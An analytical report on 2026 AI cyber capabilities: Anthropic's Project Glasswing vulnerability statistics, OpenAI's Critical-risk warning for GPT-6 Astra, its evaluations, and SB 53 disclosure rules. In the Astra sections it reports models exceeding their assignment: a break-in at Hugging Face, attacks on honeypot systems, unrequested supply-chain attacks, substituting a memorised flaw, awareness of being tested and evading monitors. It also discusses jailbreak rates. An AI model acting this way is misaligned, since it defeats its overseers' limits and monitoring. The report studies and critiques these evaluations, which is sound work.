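The largest figure, 23,019 vulnerability candidates, is the least informative. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a candidate as any distinct crash or suspected flaw before anyone has checked it. eWeek's headline, *Anthropic Mythos Finds 23,019 Vulnerability Candidates as Patching Lags* (2026), used the figure but kept the word "candidates". The model itself rated nearly three-quarters of the candidates as medium or low severity.

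Human reviewers had assessed only 28 per cent of the 6,202 findings that the model considered serious. About nine in ten of those they assessed were real, but many were less serious than the model had rated them. In all, the reviewers had confirmed 1,094 serious flaws from the scan, less than a fifth of the 6,202.

The 1,726 confirmed flaws and the 1,596 reported ones are mostly different flaws. Garrity's *Observations on Anthropic’s Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger* counts only 467 reports that reviewers had validated. Anthropic had sent the other 1,129 without checking them, which it does when maintainers prefer to get findings immediately. More than 1,200 confirmed findings had therefore not reached a maintainer, although some were probably duplicates. Anthropic described all 1,596 as "disclosed", meaning that it had told the maintainers privately.

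Maintainers had patched 97, or 6 per cent, of the flaws reported to them. Anthropic explained that most reports were still within the 90-day period, that some maintainers fix flaws without announcing it, and that many were overloaded. The first explanation has since become weaker. By 2 November the patched share had doubled to 12 per cent, but the number of reported flaws with no known patch had grown from about 1,500 to almost 4,500. Anthropic warns that a patched flaw may remain on the computers of users who have not installed the update.

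Anthropic's reporting did not speed up either. Garrity estimated in June that Anthropic would need about 2.4 years to report every candidate vulnerability at its rate so far, roughly 27 a day. From 22 May to 2 November, it reported about 21 a day, after removing duplicates from its totals. The estimate overstates the real backlog because many candidates will turn out to be false or trivial. But the model was still finding candidates faster than Anthropic could report them, and the total reached 37,966 in November.

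Other people were also finding the same flaws. Garrity noticed that several were patched before Anthropic reported them. In one case, the security company AISLE had found and fixed a flaw in the encryption library OpenSSL well before Anthropic reported it. The early fix was good for OpenSSL's users, but the overlap suggests that attackers with other tools could find some of the flaws still in Anthropic's queue.

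### What changed in the public record

The best evidence on whether Glasswing helped comes from Mosk, who used public records of software flaws rather than the partners' own counts. He compared 13 organisations (the launch partners and IBM) with 267 Chinese firms from October 2025 to September 2026. The Chinese firms could not get the model at any point, so they are a useful comparison group.

Mosk used difference-in-differences, which compares changes in the two groups' disclosures rather than their levels. He assumed that, without Glasswing, both groups' disclosures would have grown by the same proportion, and he counted any extra growth among the Glasswing firms as the effect of access. The groups' trends had not clearly differed in the months before access. When he reran the analysis as if the programme had started a year earlier, he found no effect, as he should have.

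The Glasswing firms' disclosures rose by about 120 per cent relative to the Chinese firms'. Each Glasswing firm had published 29 flaws a month on average, so the increase was about 36 a month per firm. Disclosures of the most damaging types of flaw rose by about 150 per cent, so the firms were not just publishing more trivial bugs. They also do not seem to have been clearing a backlog, because the typical time between registering a flaw and publishing it fell from 75 days to 22.

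After the firms got access to Mythos Preview, their own teams each published about 32 flaws a month, up from 4. This is the clearest sign that the model helped, but these teams account for only about a third of the total increase, or two-fifths on a broader count. Reports from outsiders also tripled, mostly from people who had not been credited with a flaw in 2024. Independent researchers did not have the model, so something else, such as better public models, must explain their share of the increase.

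Mosk also compared the Glasswing firms with 26 large companies outside China, such as banks and chip makers. This comparison showed a rise of only about 40 per cent, and the estimate is less certain. It covers only the period up to May, because some of the 26 companies may have joined the project in June. The increase relative to Chinese firms was also well below 120 per cent over those early months, so the shorter period probably explains much of the difference. The 120 per cent estimate includes months when the Glasswing firms could use several newer American models that Chinese firms could not, so it is better evidence of the effect of access to leading American models in general than of access to Mythos Preview alone.

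Before the launch, attackers exploited 1.4 per cent of the Glasswing firms' flaws within a month of publication. Mosk found that this share fell by 0.9 percentage points, or about two-thirds, relative to Chinese firms. But the number of exploited flaws did not change relative to large companies outside China.

A made-up example shows how both can be true. Suppose a firm publishes 1,000 flaws and attackers exploit 14, or 1.4 per cent. If it then publishes 2,200 and attackers still exploit 14, the share falls to about 0.6 per cent, although the firm has prevented no attacks. Attackers were not using most of the extra flaws. Fixing them may prevent attacks later, but Mosk could not yet observe that, and he calls the decline "suggestive rather than established". Over three months, the fall relative to Chinese firms was smaller and could easily be due to chance. His data rule out a doubling in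 the number of exploited flaws, but not a moderate rise or fall.

Mosk acknowledges that the Chinese firms are an imperfect comparison. They are much smaller, and even the 27 best known published only about five flaws a month each. Chinese law requires them to report flaws to a ministry within two days and restricts what they may share abroad. They also had capable AI models of their own, so the study cannot compare having AI with having none. Mosk looked for signs that China had tightened its disclosure rules around the launch and found none. When he used only the 27 best-known firms, the estimated increase fell to about 90 per cent.

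The comparison is weakest for attacks. Evidence that attackers have exploited a flaw in a Chinese product typically appears 175 days after the flaw becomes public, while for a Glasswing firm it typically appears the same day. The study follows flaws for only one to three months, so it misses most attacks on Chinese products. In the main study period, it found only eight flaws in Chinese products that attackers exploited within three months, compared with 59 at the Glasswing firms.

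Glasswing also changed where outside researchers looked for flaws. Mosk followed 7,237 of these researchers, many of whom are paid bug bounties for the flaws they report. Those who had worked only on Glasswing firms' software reported 57 per cent fewer flaws there after the launch, and about two and a half times as many in other non-Chinese companies' software. They were as likely as before to report something in a given month. They seem to have switched to other companies' software because they now had to compete with the Glasswing firms' own AI-assisted teams, though some of the decline may continue an earlier trend. Other companies may therefore have gained some protection without access to the model.

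### Why the gap matters more than the level

Landolt and colleagues use a mathematical game with three players to argue that attackers gain more than defenders if everyone gets a better model at once. A developer decides how many weeks defenders will have a new model before attackers do. A defender and an attacker then race to patch or exploit the same flaws, taking one action a week. The defender needs four successful actions, from finding the flaw to releasing a tested patch. The attacker needs two to have a working exploit, or one if there is already a patch to reverse-engineer.

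Each action succeeds with some probability κ in any week, and a player who fails tries again. An action that succeeds one time in four takes four weeks on average, so the expected time for a whole series of actions is:

expected time = 1/κ₁ + 1/κ₂ + … + 1/κₙ

The defender's side of the formula has more terms. When both players get a better model, every term shrinks, but the defender still has to finish testing and release after the attacker is ready. The table applies the formula to the paper's estimates for Claude Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, excluding attacks that start from a patch.

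| Who has which model | Attacker has an exploit after | Defender releases a patch after |
|---|---|---|
| Both have Opus 4.6 | 11.7 weeks | 13.2 weeks |
| Both have Mythos Preview | 7.1 weeks | 10.2 weeks |
| Only the defender has Mythos Preview | 11.7 weeks | 10.2 weeks |

Giving Mythos Preview to both sides doubles the attacker's lead, from about a week and a half to about three weeks, but giving it only to the defender puts the defender ahead. In the model, it then takes nine weeks for all users to install the patch, regardless of which AI the players have. An attacker who is ready early can do damage throughout that period.

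For the move from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview, the best head start in the paper's model was 24 weeks (168 days), which reduced the frequency of attacks by about a fifth compared with immediate public release. If the Glasswing partners got access at the start of March, they had at most about 100 days before Fable 5 and Mythos 5 came out, and GPT-5.5 had already narrowed the gap in April. This does not show that Anthropic ended the head start too soon, because the best head start falls to 12 weeks if the players compete over one flaw instead of two. It also depends on how much each week of delay costs the developer, for which the paper had no public data.

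The general result is more reliable than the specific number of weeks, but it assumes that the defender has more steps to complete than the attacker, which is usually true of widely used software. It also assumes that the attacker stays a full generation behind during the head start. A leak, a stolen password or a rival's release would end the advantage early, and the reported access on launch day shows that this is a practical concern.

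The success probabilities are estimates, not measurements. Landolt and colleagues asked GPT-5.1 to play five kinds of security expert and estimate how often each model would succeed. When they varied the estimates at random, giving defenders a head start was still the best choice for Mythos Preview in 95 per cent of trials. The trials test whether small errors in the estimates matter, but they do not test for a larger error common to all five roles, which is possible because one model played them all.

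The game also treats all defenders as one player who has the AI model, but in Project Glasswing most defenders did not have it. A bank outside the programme faced the same attackers as JPMorganChase, so the game's conclusion that "the defender" should get a head start does not show which defenders should get one.

### Whose software comes first

Anthropic chose the launch partners itself, without approval from any public body, and all of them had their headquarters in the United States. Mosk compares the exclusion of Chinese and Russian firms to an export control imposed by a private company, since it kept a strategic technology from some countries while others received it. Organisations outside the programme had no independent body to appeal to.

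Anthropic can reply that it had to start somewhere, and that the first partners make operating systems, browsers and cloud services used worldwide. A hospital in Kenya benefits when Microsoft fixes Windows. This is a strong argument for choosing Microsoft or the Linux Foundation, but a weaker one for choosing a single American bank. The June expansion answered part of the objection by adding more countries and giving a reason for the choice. But Anthropic still did not name the new members, so outsiders could not check whether that reason applied to them. Anthropic expected hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers to need the best tools, while its programme had about 200 members.

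Some partners also gained a commercial advantage. CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, which sell security products, could use the model while some of their competitors could not. Amazon, Google and Microsoft could earn money by selling access to it. But these companies are also well placed to protect many customers quickly, so excluding them to be fair to their rivals would have left more people exposed. Anthropic could have reduced the advantage by setting an end date for exclusive access, or by admitting any security company that met published conditions.

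The same partners supplied much of the early praise for the model. They had free credits, and some would later sell the model, so their praise is weak evidence of its quality. Their patches are better evidence, because companies do not normally like to announce dangerous flaws in their own products. Mosk's public records and the UK AI Security Institute's tests also support the claim that the model was useful, and neither relies on the partners' statements.

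Open-source maintainers have the strongest complaint, since Glasswing gave many of them extra work they had not asked for. Anthropic reported that some had asked it to slow down because they needed more time to write patches. Mosk found that large software makers fixed reported flaws as quickly as before, but he measured this only on flaws they had already fixed and published. His finding is therefore weak evidence of how quickly a volunteer with 40 reports waiting can fix them.

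Anthropic checks many of its reports before sending them to open-source maintainers, works with a project that helps maintainers sort them, and in August announced $35 million in credits for organisations that secure open-source software. The credits can pay for a model to draft patches, but someone who knows the code still has to review them. Companies using Claude Security patched more than 2,100 flaws within three weeks of its launch, working with a less capable model, while open-source maintainers had patched 97 of the flaws in Anthropic's reports. Anthropic attributes much of the difference to the companies fixing their own code, whereas open-source repairs usually depend on volunteers.

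## OpenAI's Astra: a warning issued before the tests were finished

OpenAI warned the public about its next model, Astra, while still testing it. On 7 August 2026 it wrote that "we cannot rule out critical cyber capabilities", meaning Astra might have reached Critical, the higher of the two cyber levels in its Preparedness Framework. OpenAI had never rated a model above High. It confirmed the Critical level on 1 September and launched the model two days later as GPT-6 Astra, so outsiders can compare the early warning with the evidence that followed.

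### Concluded on Thursday, announced on Friday

In the August post, OpenAI wrote that it had reached its conclusion "last night", based on a few days of internal tests and on assessments by experts. The US government already knew about the resulting delay. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, a White House official said OpenAI had "voluntarily informed the administration" of its plans.

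A model reaches Critical if it meets either of two conditions:

1. It can find zero-days and build working exploits for them without human help. The exploits must cover every level of severity and work in many critical, hardened systems that are in real use.
2. It can "devise and execute end-to-end novel strategies for cyberattacks against hardened targets" when someone gives it only a broad goal.

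A hardened system, such as a current web browser, has extra layers of protection. High, by comparison, covers automated attacks on targets that are only "reasonably hardened".

The post included no test scores. OpenAI did not name the tests or the experts, and it did not say which of the two conditions was in doubt, an omission that SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI reveals upcoming Astra model may possess ‘critical’ hacking capabilities* (2026) pointed out the same day.

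OpenAI was more specific about its precautions. It was pausing internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security rules, and monitoring every use of the model as an agent (a program that takes actions on its own). It also promised to have government agencies and safety organisations test the model. These details were the most useful part of the announcement, because outsiders could later ask whether OpenAI had done what it said.

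OpenAI had reason to want to look careful, because in July its agents had broken into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, during a security test. OpenAI said Astra was not involved. Axios also reports that Michael Dalton, a member of OpenAI's technical staff, told a security conference that week that the company had started "consciously slowing down research to enhance security".

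### What "cannot rule out" asserts

The phrase means that the evidence did not make OpenAI confident enough to conclude that Astra was below Critical. OpenAI was not saying that Astra was probably Critical, or that any test had demonstrated a Critical ability.

OpenAI gave neither a probability that the model was Critical nor a cut-off for ruling that level out, so readers could not tell whether Critical was unlikely or almost certain. If a company rules out a level only when it is at least 95 per cent sure that the model falls short of it, it would have to say "cannot rule out" whether it put the chance of Critical at 6 per cent or 90 per cent.

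The phrase also depends on how much testing a company has done, since one that has run few tests can rule out very little. OpenAI attributed its doubt to Astra's "strong enough performance" rather than to missing tests, but without scores nobody outside the company could judge how strong the performance was.

The phrase is vaguer still because Critical has two conditions. OpenAI could confirm Critical by showing that Astra met either one, but could rule it out only by showing that Astra met neither, so the warning might have reflected doubt about just one. Defenders would have liked to know which one. If Astra could find zero-days in many products, software makers needed to prepare for a surge of flaw reports, and if it could run whole attacks, companies needed to get better at spotting intruders.

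Some accounts overstated the pause or dropped the uncertainty from the warning. OECD's *OpenAI Pauses Astra AI Model Over Autonomous Cyberattack Risks* (2026), a machine-written entry in an intergovernmental organisation's AI incident monitor, reported that OpenAI had paused development of Astra, when it had paused only the work that fell short of its new security rules. Eleven days after the warning, Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported that the company "had determined" that Astra presented a Critical risk. OpenAI wrote that day that Astra "may meet" the threshold, but it also wrote that it had "determined that Astra models may have a critical level" of cyber capability, which made the "may" easy to miss.

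### The two-week training pause

The second disclosure was OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August. OpenAI said it had paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. Its largest planned training run was still on hold. Fortune described this as the first time the company had paused any development for safety reasons.

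OpenAI gave no new evidence about Astra's abilities. It still called its evidence "preliminary" and published no scores. The pause in training did not show how dangerous the model was either. In September OpenAI explained that it had paused training after the Hugging Face incident to secure the computers it trains models on. In August it had named both the incident and Astra as reasons for slowing down, and had told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically".

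The pause is better evidence that OpenAI took the risk seriously, because it disrupted the company's own work. Many Astra training and testing jobs stayed on hold until OpenAI could move them to more secure systems, and OpenAI estimated that monitoring added roughly 20 per cent to the computing cost of the monitored work. eWeek's *OpenAI Slows AI Development After Hugging Face Breach* noted that most research and product work continued, so this was not a development freeze, and relayed The Verge's view that "pacing" was a deliberately vague word. That criticism is fair, because OpenAI restarted the large training run on 28 August, four days before it told the public that Astra was Critical.

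OpenAI also announced in the August post that it would revise the Preparedness Framework. It used the same two conditions in September as in August, which gives less reason to suspect it of changing its thresholds while deciding whether a model had crossed one.

### A perfect score and 20 newer flaws

OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September 2026, said that the company now believed Astra met the Critical threshold. It reported that Astra scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, the set of 41 known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine on which Mythos Preview had achieved code execution 21 times.

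OpenAI itself doubted the score because of possible contamination, which occurs when a model has seen a test's problems or their solutions during training. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), released with the model on 3 September, describes one task on which Astra failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, then recalled a different published flaw from memory and used that instead. This still takes skill, but not the skill the benchmark is supposed to measure. A perfect score therefore does not show that Astra exploited all 41 assigned flaws. It also leaves no room to measure how much better the next model is.

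To reduce the problem, OpenAI built a second test from 20 serious flaws in the same engine that became public between June and August 2026, after Astra's knowledge cutoff. Astra could not simply remember the answers, though it could still use general techniques it had learned, as a human expert would. OpenAI wrote that Astra achieved code execution far more often than GPT-5.6 Sol, its previous best model, and used far fewer tokens. The test still has two weaknesses. It is small, so each flaw moves the score by five percentage points, and OpenAI chose the flaws, ran the test and reported the result itself.

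While attacking the 20 flaws, Astra found and used two others that were previously unknown. This is the strongest evidence from the test, because Astra cannot have memorised those two.

According to a note in the post, the results reflect "Daybreak Blue access, not the default production configuration". Daybreak, also called Trusted Access for Cyber, is OpenAI's programme for vetted security workers, and Daybreak Blue is its tier for defensive work. On tasks that asked for a working exploit to prove that a flaw was real, Astra completed 2.4 per cent with ordinary access and 92 per cent with Daybreak Blue, according to the system card.

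OpenAI was right to test the less restricted version, since the threshold concerns what the model can do and safeguards can fail. But the perfect score came from a version that most customers could not use, and readers who missed the note would not have known this. News reports also simplified the tests. *OpenAI to limit access to Astra model's advanced cyber features* (Forlini, 2026) merged the two tests, describing ExploitBench as a benchmark of 20 flaws that OpenAI had built.

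Comparisons with other companies' models need similar care. Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check* reports that Astra scored 42.4 per cent on ExploitGym, while Mythos Preview had scored 17 per cent. But OpenAI tested Astra on a revised version of the benchmark with no time limit, whereas Mythos Preview had two hours per flaw.

### Two hardened targets, or many?

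OpenAI's expert assessments came closer to what the Critical definition describes. Staff gave Astra a goal, the target's source code and common research tools, then supervised it for safety without offering ideas. Astra found new flaws in a browser and combined them into an exploit that escaped the browser's sandbox and ran commands on the computer. Within 12 hours, it also found new flaws in an operating system and used them to give an ordinary user full control of the system.

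According to the system card, Astra first exploited the browser after 29 hours, but that version turned out to lack some of the released product's protections. OpenAI then asked Astra to adapt the exploit to the official release, which took another 12 hours. The post of 1 September did not mention the less protected version. This omission made the result look more straightforward than it was, but did not change the conclusion.

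The security company Irregular provided the card's only outside test of cyber ability. On a benchmark of real software and hardware, Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. Astra's successes included zero-days in browsers, mobile phones and cloud databases. Irregular also used CyScenarioBench, a set of long attack scenarios on which GPT-5.3-Codex had scored zero in February. Astra's average success rate there was 59 per cent, up from 27 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol.

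Irregular saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets, and neither model solved any of the seven hardest challenges. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* adds that Astra left most of the Medium and Hard challenges unsolved.

These results do not clearly meet the first condition, which requires exploits in "many" hardened systems. OpenAI described one browser and one operating system, and Irregular's testing produced no success against any fully hardened system, though the two companies may mean different things by "hardened". Even in September, OpenAI did not specify which condition Astra had met. Its summary for general readers resembles the first condition but replaces "hardened" with the looser "well-protected".

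The published evidence clearly shows a large improvement over GPT-5.6 Sol. Outsiders could not reproduce OpenAI's judgement on whether Astra met the exact terms of the definition. If OpenAI was wrong, it erred on the safe side, since a Critical label leads to stronger safeguards.

### The safety figures in the same post

OpenAI used its 1 September post to reassure readers as well as warn them. It made two main comparisons between Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol, and both are more favourable to Astra than they first appear.

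The first was that Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests on a set of cyber jailbreak tests, while GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59 per cent. Two days later, OpenAI explained in the system card that it had used AI attackers to write prompts that would defeat earlier models. GPT-5.6 Sol was therefore bound to do badly, and the gap is weak evidence of how the two models treat ordinary requests. Astra had also trained against some of the same attackers. OpenAI partly corrected for this by taking half the prompts from an attacker it had kept out of training. Astra is probably harder to trick, but the size of the improvement is uncertain. Forlini pointed out that Astra still complied with 8.5 per cent of the requests, though further safeguards in the released product might block those.

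The second comparison came from a honeypot test, in which the tester plants a tempting target that a well-behaved model should leave alone. OpenAI gave each model extremely hard hacking tasks and placed an easier route to the answer in nearby systems outside the assignment. GPT-5.6 Sol attacked the forbidden systems in 56 per cent of the tests, while Astra never did.

A difference that large is unlikely to be chance, but the test covers only one narrow kind of failure. OpenAI designed it after the Hugging Face incident to see whether Astra would repeat that failure. On 9 September, the company added a caution to the card that the result gives "limited evidence about other tasks" and does not establish that Astra would stay within every boundary in real use. The caution should have appeared beside the figure on 1 September.

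The claims in the post also come from different set-ups. The exploit scores were obtained with Daybreak Blue access, the refusal figures came from the model without the product's safeguards, and the honeypot test was run with cyber safeguards either switched off or only observing. Each choice makes sense for its own test. Together, the results can suggest a single product that can exploit everything for a user with the right access and does not misbehave for anyone, but no test had examined such a product.

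| Claim on 1 September | What an outsider could check |
|---|---|
| 100% on ExploitBench | The benchmark is public, but repeating the test requires Daybreak Blue access |
| Better than GPT-5.6 Sol on 20 recent flaws | The flaws are public, but OpenAI's test is internal |
| Two zero-days found during that test | The software's maintainers can confirm them |
| Exploits for a browser and an operating system | Very little, because OpenAI withheld the products' names |
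| 91.5% of jailbreak requests refused | Anyone can try other jailbreaks on the released model, but not repeat OpenAI's test |
| No attempts on the honeypots | ExploitGym is public, but the planted targets are OpenAI's own |

OpenAI had good reason not to name products that might still be vulnerable. It could have published hashes of its exploit reports, as Anthropic had done in April, but neither the post nor the card contains any. The capability claims still had more outside support than the safety claims, because Irregular had independently found a large improvement in hacking skill.

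### "Our most aligned model to date"

An aligned model does what its users and developers intend and stays within the limits they set. In the 1 September post, OpenAI called Astra "our most aligned model to date". According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute reported in late September that Astra had completed attacks nobody had requested, on software outside the assignment, in 29.2 per cent of simulation runs with cyber safeguards switched off.

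The same test produced rates of 6.3 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol and zero for the older GPT-5.5. Astra did much worse than GPT-5.6 Sol on this test, though it had done much better on OpenAI's honeypot test. Both results can be accurate, since a model may have learned to avoid one kind of misconduct and not another. But "most aligned" describes the model as a whole, so the claim holds only if the model also does at least reasonably well on tests its developer did not design.

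OpenAI had other evidence for the claim. It replayed more than 54,000 coding tasks from its own staff, and its monitoring system flagged serious misbehaviour in 34 of Astra's responses and 73 of GPT-5.6 Sol's. Astra also caused fewer unintended outcomes than Sol, such as unauthorised purchases, in simulated office work. These tests are closer to what most customers do than the institute's difficult hacking exercises are. The institute acknowledged that Astra may have behaved as it did in those exercises because it detected signs of a simulation.

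That uncertainty affects the favourable results too. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, had three days with Astra. It found that the model's reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 41 to 51 per cent of samples, depending on how long the model reasoned. Apollo concluded that low rates of misbehaviour in its tests were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment either way.

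OpenAI's system card of 3 September included the institute's first results, which already showed unrequested attacks in simulation. It also reported that these attacks became rare, 2 in 500, when the instructions more explicitly ruled out using the internet. The 1 September post did not mention the problem, and neither did OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), a launch-day summary that lists "the most important things to know" about the model's safety and calls Astra better at staying within its authorised scope. Most readers would have seen that claim about scope without seeing the test results that undercut it.

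*GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, from Socket, a company that protects open-source software, argued that the launch announcement left out independent findings that contradicted the picture of a "far better-behaved model". The objection is correct, although OpenAI did disclose some bad news. The overview states that Astra's reasoning had become harder to monitor, and that the model could sometimes evade OpenAI's monitors when testers told it to. Patience (2026), in *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra*, an analyst's note on the launch, highlighted the decline in monitorability alongside the benchmark scores. OpenAI could have added a sentence on the institute's finding to the same list.

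Punto Informatico's *GPT-6 Astra può eseguire attacchi supply chain* reports that OpenAI later suspended the launch of the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, because its safeguards might not be enough to contain such behaviour in future models.

### Daybreak and GPT-6 Cyber

At launch, ordinary users got a version of Astra that could review code for flaws but blocked most attempts to build exploits. OpenAI reserved the advanced abilities for a small group of alpha testers. According to Forlini, the group included the US government and organisations that protect critical infrastructure, but OpenAI would not name the others. Outsiders therefore knew less about who had Astra's full abilities than about who was in Project Glasswing, because Anthropic had named that project's 11 launch partners.

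Restricting the model also denied some defenders access. At the September briefing covered in Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*, OpenAI researcher Fouad Matin argued that the model's cyber abilities would help defenders fix serious weaknesses but could make attackers more effective without suitable safeguards. OpenAI admitted that its monitors might interrupt legitimate tasks, including some unrelated to security. This warning was more useful to customers than the Critical label because it described what might go wrong with their own work.

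On 5 November OpenAI introduced GPT-6 Cyber, a specialised model that it said outperformed Astra on most cyber tasks. Shao (2026) reports in *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model* that researchers used it to find 81 previously unknown, high-severity flaws in the Firefox browser. They also built working exploits for 948 flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, and 588 of those flaws were previously unknown. A July study with GPT-5.6 Sol had produced less than a fifth as many Linux exploits.

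Those figures come from OpenAI, though the maintainers of Firefox and Linux are well placed to confirm or dispute them. The comparison with July would be more informative if it included the time and money spent on each study, since a larger search finds more flaws even with the same model.

At first, only selected customers in Daybreak Red, the tier for simulated attacks and other advanced work, could use GPT-6 Cyber. OpenAI planned to give the rest of that tier access within weeks. Meanwhile, it was giving more defenders access to Astra through Daybreak Blue.

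GPT-6 Cyber also shows a limit of the Critical label. Critical is the highest level on OpenAI's cyber scale, so a model better at hacking than Astra cannot be rated any higher. The public will therefore learn about further increases in risk only from the details OpenAI chooses to publish.

The launch also had a commercial purpose. Shao counts the model as OpenAI's fourth for cybersecurity that year and cites a forecast by the research firm Gartner that worldwide spending on AI cybersecurity would nearly double in 2026, to $51.3 billion. Forlini had reported in September that OpenAI saw cybersecurity sales as a critical source of revenue.

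### The network that was supposed to hold

The best later evidence on the August warning came on 1 December, when the UK AI Security Institute published results from Zero Energy, its hardest cyber range. Zero Energy simulates the network of a company doing sensitive research and, unlike earlier ranges, has no planted way in. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that the institute had expected no model released in 2026 to defeat it.

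Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 of its completed runs and the newer GPT-6.2 Astra in all 12. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The Wilson calculation applied earlier to Mythos Preview puts GPT-6 Astra's true success rate on this range above roughly 74 per cent. A typical run took GPT-6 Astra 42.6 hours and cost $429, compared with 15.4 hours and $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra.

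This result is directly relevant to the second Critical condition, which concerns a model carrying out entire attacks on hardened targets when given only a broad goal. The models received only an objective, and the institute saw them develop and test new techniques. The result also suggests that the boundary between High and Critical marked a real difference, since the model below it never succeeded.

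Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026) lists the institute's caveats about the result. The range had automated protection but no security team to notice and respond to an intruder, some of the usual Windows defences were off, and the models ran without safeguards. A configuration error also gave the models more access to internal systems than the institute had intended. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities* reports that Peter Haigh of the National Cyber Security Centre, the British government's cyber-defence agency, cautioned against reading the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation. He still urged companies to fix flaws in exposed systems within hours rather than days.

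### Was it right to warn so early?

Events have mostly supported the August warning. OpenAI suspected a Critical ability, tested further and concluded within a month that the ability was real. It had not promised such a follow-up when it labelled GPT-5.3-Codex High as a precaution. An independent institute later found something close to the ability OpenAI had reported. If OpenAI had waited until September to issue the warning, it would have kept a serious suspicion to itself for more than three weeks while it continued to train and test the model.

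OpenAI's public warning that Astra might be Critical also made it awkward for the company to release the model without stronger safeguards or to stop addressing the question. Axios suggested that this could be the first time a leading laboratory had committed to slowing work on its own model over cyber concerns, and contrasted it with Anthropic, which in February had weakened its own pledge to pause.

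The warning did less to give others time. The launch came 27 days after the first post, compared with 57 days between OpenAI's general warning of December 2025 and GPT-5.3-Codex. Defenders did not learn of any particular flaw or product to work on, and most could not use Astra to look for flaws. Outside testers did not gain much either. Apollo had its three days, and the UK AI Security Institute noted that limited time had restricted the depth of its monitoring tests. OpenAI benefited most from the delay, which it used to secure its own systems. That was worthwhile, given what its agents had done in July.

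An early warning without data can also alarm people without informing them. *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026), an article dated 10 August on Rep. Ted Lieu's website, placed the news among a series of AI security incidents and reported that US lawmakers were stepping up efforts to introduce an "AI Kill Switch" bill. Those incidents probably did more than Astra to prompt the bill. But the August post did not identify the specific threat or harm that Lieu had said he needed in order to legislate.

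According to SiliconANGLE, OpenAI had introduced Astra to the public only the previous Sunday, when it announced that the model had solved 10 long-standing mathematical problems. Within a week, readers had heard that Astra was brilliant and that it might be dangerous, and both messages implied that it was powerful. The weeks of delay and the interrupted training are evidence that the warning was not only marketing, though OpenAI would have needed to do some of that security work after the Hugging Face incident anyway.

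Announcing an unfinished model's abilities may also attract thieves. OpenAI disclosed that it had an unusually valuable model and that some of its internal work did not yet meet its new security standards. It reduced the risk of theft by pausing that work and strengthening protection of the model's weights. The post probably gave rivals little they could use, since it contained no methods or results.

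OpenAI could have named the condition in doubt and compared Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol on a single test. This would have made the warning more informative with almost no risk of helping an attacker. OpenAI published Astra's ExploitBench score 25 days later, so it probably didn't leave every figure out of the August warning to keep the results secret. It may not have trusted the numbers yet. If so, it could have said that in the warning.

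## What the law requires developers to say, and forbids them to misstate

OpenAI did not have to warn the public about Astra in August 2026, because neither California's AI safety law nor the European Union's requires a public warning while a developer is still testing a model. But it had to publish a report on the model's risks by the time it launched Astra on 3 September. California has required such reports from the largest developers since the start of 2026.

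### Whom SB 53 covers and what they must publish

The California law, *Senate Bill No. 53* (California Legislature, 2025), usually called SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025). It applies to any company that has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, including those used in later training. Most of the duties that matter for cyber risk fall only on "large" developers, meaning those that, with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

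A large developer must publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must explain how the company sets capability thresholds, what protections it adds when a model reaches one, how it uses outside evaluators and how it protects unreleased weights from theft. The company chooses the thresholds itself. If it materially changes the framework, it has 30 days to publish the new version and its reasons. It could apparently loosen a threshold, launch a model under the new rule and explain the change a few weeks later.

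The second document is a transparency report, due "before, or concurrently with," the deployment of a new or substantially modified model. In the report, a large developer must summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and the extent to which outsiders took part. A system card can serve as the report.

These rules made launch-day publication, already common among the leading companies, a legal minimum. In 2025, Google launched Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks before it published a safety report. A similar delay would now break the law if the model were large enough to be covered. But the rules give defenders no notice before launch, and they require only summaries. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.3-Codex left out the pass marks for its cyber tests, and nothing in SB 53 clearly required the company to include them.

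### Does early access count as deployment?

SB 53 defines deployment as making a model available to a third party for use, modification, copying or combination with other software, but excludes access given for the "primary purpose" of developing or evaluating the model. A developer can therefore send an unreleased model to the UK AI Security Institute without publishing anything. Access for selected customers is harder to classify because the law does not define "primary purpose" or set a minimum number of users.

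Project Glasswing falls in this gap. Anthropic published its system card for Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April, after many partners had been using the model for several weeks. If the partners were mainly repairing their own software, the report was arguably due in March. Anthropic could answer that they were mainly evaluating the model, since Logan Graham told Axios that feedback from early users had shaped the launch. Both readings are plausible. Google's Gemini 4 Argon raises the same question, because vetted security workers got access 13 days before Google published its detailed account of the risks. A shorter model card on the first day might have been enough.

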